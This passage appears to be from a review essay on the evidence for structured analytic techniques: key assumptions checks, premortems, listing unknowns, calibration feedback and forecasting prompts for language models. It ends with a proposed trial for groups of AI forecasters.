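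The experiment could not test the discovery of unnoticed premises, which may be the most valuable part of a key assumptions check. The analysts received all four hypotheses and all the relevant facts in advance. They also worked alone and averaged only 14 months' experience. Dhami and colleagues argue that the method should perform better on such a tidy problem than on real intelligence, where evidence is ambiguous and sometimes deceptive. This is convincing for weighing evidence, but a tidy problem gives people little opportunity to discover what they have left out.

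In published tests, analysis of competing hypotheses as a whole has done little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may sometimes have made it worse, although some of the method's steps could be useful.

Mandel and colleagues had more success applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' finished estimates. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each falls by five points. This reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across analysts then reduced it to 0.09. Much of the gain from averaging would have occurred even with random numbers, because averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. But 0.09 is lower than the error of 0.135 from giving every tribe 25%, and averaging more analysts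 also brought the ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which averaging random numbers did not. A forecasting group that collects private probabilities during a check could do the same in a few minutes.

### How a technique can make judgments worse

Mandel and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on expert forecasts, think that intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques because the techniques sounded right. A few respected insiders devised them from experience, Congress required their use after the Iraq failure, and allied services followed the most powerful agencies. No one had to show at any stage that the techniques worked. Most ideas that seem good fail when researchers test them, so Mandel and Tetlock think plausibility justifies testing a technique but can't replace the test.

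They also warn that the techniques can add noise, meaning random variation between judgments of the same evidence. Each step requires a subjective decision, and the instructions are often ambiguous. In analysis of competing hypotheses, "consistent" could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or just that they seem to fit together. The British experiment supports this concern. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose own scoring rules could be assessed. Organisations also use different procedures under the same name. Dhami and colleagues point out that a British Defence Intelligence manual tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores, which differs from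 the usual method.

An assumptions check can have the same problem. Suppose two people rate four independent assumptions, all of which must hold for a conclusion to be true. If they use the scale differently, so that one gives each assumption 90% and the other gives each 80%, the conclusion has a probability of 66% for the first person and 41% for the second. A group that never compares its members' ratings won't know how much noise this adds.

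Mandel and Tetlock's most important objection for forecasters is that warnings about overconfidence push everyone in the same direction. A person who repeatedly hears that experts are overconfident may lower every probability, including those that were already too low. The forecaster described earlier, who says 90% for events that happen seven times in ten, would improve their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22 by saying 80%. But a forecaster who says 70% for events that happen nine times in ten would worsen their score from 0.13 to 0.18 by saying 60%.

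There is good evidence that some analysts resemble the second forecaster. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that the analysts were underconfident. As Mandel and colleagues recount, making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the bias. A common formula for this is

adjusted p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a value of a above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%. The right value of a has to come from past results, because the same adjustment would harm an overconfident forecaster.

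The Canadian results are a strong argument against assuming that every group needs to become more cautious, although the Canadian analysts may not be typical, and the national security officials in a study by Jeffrey Friedman were overconfident. Before a group of AI forecasters holds a check to reduce overconfidence, it should score its past forecasts to see whether it is overconfident. If its members are usually 70% confident but right 90% of the time, a check that produces a long list of doubts could make their forecasts worse.

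### Heuer's defence and the case for transparency

In an online discussion among teachers of intelligence analysis in August 2010, Heuer responded to calls for tests. He thought common sense was enough to conclude that analysts generally do better if they start with several hypotheses and look for evidence that conflicts with each. He doubted that researchers could run a good experiment on this, and he was inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly reproduce how the agencies use the method.

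He had some grounds for doubt. He had observed in 2009 that no part of the American intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically, and most experiments have studied individuals, although the techniques are supposed to help groups. But an experiment can be informative without matching office conditions exactly. If a method fails on a problem where all the evidence is clear and reliable, its defenders need to explain why it would succeed on a harder one. The analysis of competing hypotheses also seemed like common sense, yet the British analysts trained in it were no more accurate than the others. It is also not enough to say that the check can't hurt, because it takes up hours that a group could have spent gathering evidence.

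Other defenders of the techniques base their case less on accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques, including key assumptions checks, force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine other explanations systematically. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent and do not have to predict who will win. On this view, an intelligence paper can be valuable even if its main forecast is no more accurate than one made without the techniques. An official who sees that a judgment depends on one assumption can reject the assumption or watch for signs that it is failing.

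This is a better argument for the check than the claim that it improves accuracy, but it also needs testing. In the British experiment, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison reached conclusions that matched their earlier reasoning. Anyone who read those nine tables to learn why the analysts reached their conclusions would have been misled. A group that publishes a register should therefore confirm that its headline probability follows from the entries, especially if someone adjusted the probability at the end.

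Artner and colleagues suggest experiments that compare a group of analysts using a particular technique with a control group that does not use it. For the key assumptions check, these would have to be fairly large. The difference in accuracy between the two halves of the British sample was 0.45 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

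n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.45² ≈ 78

participants on each side, three times as many as the British experiment had. If people do the check in groups of five, each group counts as one participant, and the trial needs 780 people. An intelligence agency is unlikely to spare that many analysts. Researchers could recruit amateur forecasters instead and have each group answer dozens of questions that resolve within a few months. More questions would make each group's score less noisy, so fewer groups would be needed.

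## Experiments on listing unknowns, imagining failure and receiving feedback

Psychologists have tested several steps that the key assumptions check shares with other methods. In the closest match, people write down what they don't know before they say how confident they are.

### Listing unknowns

In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) define an unknown as a value that a person does not know but that would change their confidence if they learned it. Assumptions often hide such unknowns. For example, a forecaster who doesn't know whether investment in AI will keep growing can simply assume that it will.

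Their first study involved 134 students, who answered trivia questions with two possible answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For three of the questions, the students also listed reasons for feeling more or less sure. They later rated each reason from 1 (about something known) to 7 (about something unknown). On these questions, their average confidence was 67.4% but they got only 62.2% right, so they were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. Overconfidence was 3.8 points lower for each one-point increase in the reason ratings. However, this may be because people who already felt unsure had more unknowns to mention.

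Walters and colleagues ran an experiment with 254 participants, who answered eight questions with four options each. A randomly chosen group wrote down two missing pieces of information that would have helped them answer. Another group used an older technique called "consider the alternative" and wrote down two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected. The rest just answered the questions.

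| Exercise | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| List two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| List two reasons for a rejected option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points, or about a third. Lower confidence accounts for 4.3 of those points, and a higher share of correct answers accounts for the other 3.7. The increase in correct answers could easily be due to chance, since knowing that you lack a fact rarely tells you which answer to pick. People who considered the alternative were no less confident than those who did no exercise, but they got more answers right, perhaps because some noticed that the option they had rejected was better.

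A third study tested whether listing unknowns lowers everyone's confidence or only confidence that is too high. 250 people from an online panel answered ten two-option questions in the ordinary way, then ten more using one of the two exercises. Among the 121 who listed unknowns, overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Nearly all of the reduction came from four subjects on which people tended to be overconfident, such as the calories in food. Overconfidence on those four subjects fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. On five other subjects, people were already well calibrated or underconfident, and the exercise made little difference (overconfidence went from −2.6 points to −3.9).

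There is only weak evidence for this selective effect, which would let a group of AI forecasters safely list unknowns without first finding out whether it is overconfident. The reduction was 7.2 points larger on the first four subjects than on the other five, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 14.8, so the true difference could be zero. People also always did the exercise after ten ordinary questions, so practice may have contributed to the reduction. Those who considered the alternative had the same practice, and their overconfidence fell by only 1.1 points, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

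Walters and colleagues also note that the exercise can only bring up unknowns people are able to recognise. A prompt could remind an analyst who knows that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium to ask whether Iraq had any, but it could not help someone who had never heard of enrichment. AI forecasters face the same problem with premises built into their models. The AI Futures Project, for example, did not realise that its older model assumed software progress would not get harder. A request to list two unknowns would probably not have revealed this, though an outsider who had built a different model might have noticed it.

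### Lower confidence and better calibration

An exercise that makes people less confident does not necessarily make them better calibrated. Suppose that a forecaster's average confidence exceeds their accuracy by b points, and that an exercise lowers their confidence by k points whatever the question. The gap is now b − k, which is closer to zero than b only if

b > k / 2

Listing unknowns lowered average confidence by 5 points in the third study. If it did so on every topic, it would help anyone who was overconfident by more than 2.5 points and harm anyone less overconfident than that, including people who had been perfectly calibrated. To tell whether an exercise improves calibration, researchers therefore need to test it on some questions where people are not overconfident.

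In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial training course of three to four hours. The course gives feedback on practice questions and teaches an estimation routine in which people assume their first estimate is wrong and explain why. In each test, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had the larger population, and gave 90% confidence ranges for the populations of 20 cities.

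Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1 after the course, but the final figure is this low because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The analysts' ranges had been far too narrow, and the course improved them greatly (d = 1.17, where d is the effect size in standard deviations). On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident from the start, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). The average gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction, was still 19 points after the course, down from 33.

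The analysts' confidence fell on both the statements and the ranges. If they had become better at sensing when they were likely to be wrong, it should have fallen on the ranges but risen on the statements. Testing only the ranges would therefore have made the course look like a success. Analysts who improved more on one task also did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less confident. Its materials emphasize overconfidence, with a chart that has two grades of overconfidence and only one of underconfidence. The study had no untrained group, so taking the test twice may explain part of the change.

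The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as the standard for judging methods meant to reduce bias. This would improve on measuring confidence alone, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that someone who always states the base rate, the share of such events that usually happen, can look better calibrated than someone who tries to work out which events will happen. The second forecaster may be far more useful, so a good evaluation also measures discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.

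### Imagining that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a team leader announces that a plan has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down every reason they can think of. The members then take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. Forecasters can easily adapt this by asking, "It is July 2028, and METR's best time horizon is only 60 hours. What happened?" People doing a key assumptions check consider whether a premise might be false, whereas people doing a premortem assume the failure and look for the premise that caused it.

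Gary Klein, the psychologist who described the premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, cited a 1989 experiment to support it. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. *The premortem*, an online chapter on the evidence, points out that the experiment found only that people gave about 30% more reasons. The researchers had not assessed whether the reasons were good.

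Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, the technique lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The experiment measured how confident the students felt, but nobody knew how confident they should have been, so it cannot show whether their calibration improved.

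A later experiment had a similar result with a much simpler plan, which gave students five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to imagine that the plan had failed, imagine that it had succeeded, or do an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (d = 0.81). In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in groups. The two formats did not differ significantly, but with so few students the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

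*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of studies, with 2,345 participants in all. The studies covered basketball playoff predictions (937 people), fantasy football (708), personal health goals (615) and anagrams (85). Participants imagined a bad outcome, a good outcome or an outcome of no particular kind, or did no exercise, though not every study had all four groups. Those who imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. That comparison could exaggerate the effect of a premortem, because imagining success may raise confidence. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, however, only the premortem group differed from the group that did the unrelated task.

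Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who did a premortem gave more reasons outside their own control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer that involved their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as researching the question or updating their prediction. AI forecasters could easily do the same by blaming an imagined failure on a war or a financial crash. Both are possible, but neither would lead them to ask whether they had chosen the wrong doubling time. A group leader could avoid this by asking each member for at least one reason that would be the forecasters' own fault.

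There is better evidence that premortems help people find problems. *The premortem* describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams found more risks that a panel of senior academics considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the severe, hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. An assumptions check has a similar purpose, but this experiment used a technical project whose problems the researchers already knew.

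Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017) is unusual in examining what happened when people carried out their plans. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after a standard military review of the plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. But in a second experiment, 72 people used either a premortem or a "worst-case scenario" exercise, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions produced. Much of the benefit may therefore come from thinking seriously about failure in some form, rather than from the premortem's particular wording.

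### Lists that make people more confident

Some lists have the opposite effect. Researchers have recommended that people assign a probability to every possible outcome instead of giving only a best guess, on the theory that this forces them to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people's 90% ranges were wider. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that participants had given some probability to every range merely because it was on the screen. In two of their studies, some participants first ticked the ranges they thought possible, and more than 60% of them then gave some probability to a range they had not ticked.

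In ten studies, more than 11,000 people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. After making a best guess, some participants divided 100% among eight to ten ranges of outcomes. Everyone then rated the chance that their best guess was right or nearly right. Nine of the studies had a comparison group that went straight from the guess to the rating. In five of the nine, people who had divided up the probabilities were about 4 to 5 percentage points more confident in their guess than the comparison group. In the other four, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants were already overconfident. In one study of American football, they thought they had a 60.5% chance of being within five points of a team's score, but they were right 37.7% of the time.

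Hu and Simmons had expected the exercise to reduce confidence. They think it raised confidence instead because most people put more than half of the probability on the three ranges nearest their original guess, and then took their own numbers as confirmation of that guess. Asking people for their second- and third-best guesses also raised their confidence. When people only ticked the ranges they thought possible, their confidence fell slightly in one study and did not change in two others.

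A check could backfire in the same way. A group that rates eight assumptions and marks seven "supported" may leave the meeting more confident than it arrived. Nobody has tested this. The studies used online volunteers instead of experts, and the effect shrank as people made more predictions. But they suggest that a group should spend most of a check on what it does not know about each assumption, as in the exercise by Walters and colleagues, rather than on assigning ratings.

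The length of the list may matter too. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking people to think of many other ways an event could have turned out can strengthen hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a past event was predictable all along. People struggle to complete a long list and seem to take the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes were unlikely. Walters and colleagues asked for only two unknowns, but an organiser who demands ten from each forecaster could persuade them that there is little to worry about.

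Splitting an event into parts can also distort judgments of its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Walters and colleagues cite a related finding by Fox and Clemen (2005) that people who judge n possible outcomes tend to give each a probability too close to 1/n, especially on subjects they know little about.

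Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious delay in AI progress at 20%. The group then lists four possible main causes: a financial crash, a chip shortage, a legal limit and a slowdown in research. If the forecaster gives each one 8%, the total rises to 32% without any new evidence. The higher figure may be an improvement if the forecaster had forgotten about chips, but otherwise it just results from listing the causes separately. Because the register for the 400-hour projection leans towards delay, this effect would push its forecast later. A group can test for the effect by asking half its members to judge delay as a whole and the other half to judge each cause.

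### Two minutes of feedback

A much easier remedy is to tell people how overconfident others in their position have been. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey, run between 2015 and 2023, of 1,894 national security officials studying at four military colleges, who came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

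Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short explanation before they began. It said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have done better by being less certain, and it included a chart of the errors. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The readers still did worse than someone who always answered 50%, but the gap was about 40% smaller than it was for the officials who had not seen the explanation.

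Caution accounted for 91% of the improvement (95% interval 65% to 148%). The officials' answers were on average 28 points away from 50% without the explanation and 23 points away with it. Lower confidence improved calibration in this case because 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts were underconfident would probably have done worse after reading the same explanation.

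Feedback is therefore a serious alternative to the key assumptions check. It takes two minutes instead of an afternoon, and a randomised experiment with a large sample of professionals measured its effect on accuracy. But it requires a track record that shows which way people err. The survey of AI forecasts for 2025 doesn't provide one, because its median forecasts were wrong in both directions and don't show whether individual forecasters were overconfident. Feedback also doesn't identify which premise is weak, so it can't replace a register for someone who needs to know what to watch.

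Longer training has helped too. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice studied 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. The study compared matched students, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the students made real forecasts and the benefit did not depend on a single sitting.

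People often cannot tell when they need such help. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts of the results of 100 research projects and found that people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Giving the most confident member of a group the most influence could therefore make the group's forecast worse.

Friedman found another bias that a group can correct during a check. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110% on average, so people were too inclined to believe whichever statement they saw. A group could ask half its members how likely it is that "the horizon will keep doubling at least every four months",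 and the other half how likely it is that "the horizon will not keep doubling that fast". If the averages are 70% and 40%, the wording has added about 10 points in total, and the group can reduce both averages so that they add up to 100%.

### Prompts for language models

Such exercises are easy to test on language models, because researchers can give a model the same question many times and change only the instructions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to an assumptions check in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions about events between the end of the models' training data and the end of that year. Each model answered every question with 38 different prompts. One prompt simply asked for a probability, and the others added an instruction.

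| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| Explicit sources of uncertainty | −0.005 | 14.2 points |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

The first three instructions did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They also did not lower the models' confidence, and the premortem moved the forecasts further from 50%. This may be partly because the models' answers were already fairly close to 50%, which left little overconfidence to remove. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts more extreme and clearly less accurate. A second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which included OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, found no prompt that reliably helped.

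Those models are now old, but prompting has not worked much better on newer ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on scientific hypotheses. Prompting made their probabilities slightly better calibrated but worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. Training models with a reward for accurate probabilities improved both. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), this kind of training also lowered Brier scores and calibration errors on 965 questions not used in training. Such training is similar to scored practice for people, and the results fit the evidence that feedback helps people. A list of assumptions might still help a model with a long research task, even if it adds nothing to a quick answer.

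### From trivia questions to forecasts for 2030

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and most of the questions had answers somebody already knew. A person listing unknowns about a car engine could look up each one, but whether AI research will slow down in 2029 depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Forecasters can still name many such unknowns, but they cannot know how much of the uncertainty their list covers.

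The officials also made 2,546 predictions about future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. They were even more overconfident about these than about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. Nearly all the judgments in the survey concerned facts, so it gives little direct evidence of how much two minutes of reading would help with forecasts, and none about forecasts several years ahead. The officials took only one survey, so it can't show whether the effect lasted until the following week.

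In AI forecasting, the form of a question could matter more than its subject. Kelly and Mandel found that the same analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges for the populations of cities and underconfident when they judged statements about those populations. AI forecasters use both forms. For example, they might give an 80% range for the date when AI can do month-long work, and a 70% probability that this happens by 2028. An exercise that lowers their confidence could improve the first forecast by widening the range, but make the second worse. Forecasters should therefore score the two forms separately before deciding what help they need.

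An AI forecaster also has to decide what "less confident" means. On a two-option question it means moving towards 50%, and for a date it means spreading the probability over both earlier and later years. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2035 would become less confident by changing these to 30% and 80%. Many people would instead express caution by lowering both numbers, which amounts to predicting slower progress. None of the experiments could have detected this mistake, because none included questions about when a technology would arrive.

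Given the results on listing unknowns and on premortems, a key assumptions check would probably lower the confidence of at least some AI forecasters. There is much less reason to expect it to improve their forecasts, because improvement depends on how overconfident they were before the check and whether their lists include the assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

### A trial of the whole check

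Researchers could begin with a cheap online study to test whether listing unknowns has a selective effect. In the third study by Walters and colleagues, 121 people listed unknowns, and the estimated difference between the two kinds of subject was 7.2 points. If that is the true difference, a repeat would need about 275 people listing unknowns to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Half of them should list unknowns in the first block of questions, to rule out the effect of practice.

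The main trial would use groups of five forecasters. Each group would answer 40 questions about AI that resolve within a year, ten on each of four topics: time horizons, benchmark scores, company revenue and regulation. Members would first give their probabilities privately. A random half of the groups would then carry out a key assumptions check on each topic, while the other half spent the same three hours discussing the evidence however they liked. The time would be equal because any benefit of the check might otherwise come from three more hours of thought. Half of the groups in each condition would also spend two minutes reading feedback about the errors of earlier forecasters. Everyone would then forecast again.

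Suppose the check works about as well as Friedman's explanation, which improved scores by 0.26 standard deviations. The earlier sample-size formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26² ≈ 232 groups on each side, or more than 2,300 people. Researchers can run a smaller trial if they use the first set of forecasts to adjust for luck, since a surprising outcome hurts a group's scores both before and after the check. If the correlation between the two scores is r, the required number of groups is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the trial needs 84 groups on each side, or 840 people. Researchers can test the feedback on the same people, since half of the groups receive it.

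To learn whether the check does more than lower confidence, the researchers could reduce the confidence of the other groups' forecasts by arithmetic:

adjusted p = 0.5 + s × (p − 0.5)

They would choose s so that the adjusted forecasts were, on average, as close to 50% as those of the groups that did the check. In Friedman's experiment, s would be 0.23 / 0.28 = 0.82, which turns 90% into 83%. If the check groups scored no better than these adjusted forecasts, moving every forecast toward 50% by the same proportion would have worked at least as well as the check. If they scored better, the check must have helped people work out which of their forecasts deserved less confidence.

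*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score severely penalises near-certainty in a wrong answer. The researchers should add a measure of discrimination, and publish their analysis plan before the questions resolve so that they cannot pick whichever score favours the check.

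All the groups would answer the same questions, so one unexpectedly strong AI model could determine the answers to ten of them at once, and recruiting more people would not solve this problem. Any exercise that lowers confidence will look good in a year full of surprises and harmful in a predictable one. The trial should therefore run for at least three rounds, with new questions each time, and include topics on which earlier forecasters were underconfident as well as some on which they were overconfident.

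Each group should also answer ten questions that resolve between 2028 and 2030, and seal its answers with its list of assumptions. Ten questions are too few to measure accuracy well. But when a forecast fails, the researchers could open the lists and count how many groups had named the assumption that turned out to be false. They could also check whether those groups had given the forecast a lower probability because of it.
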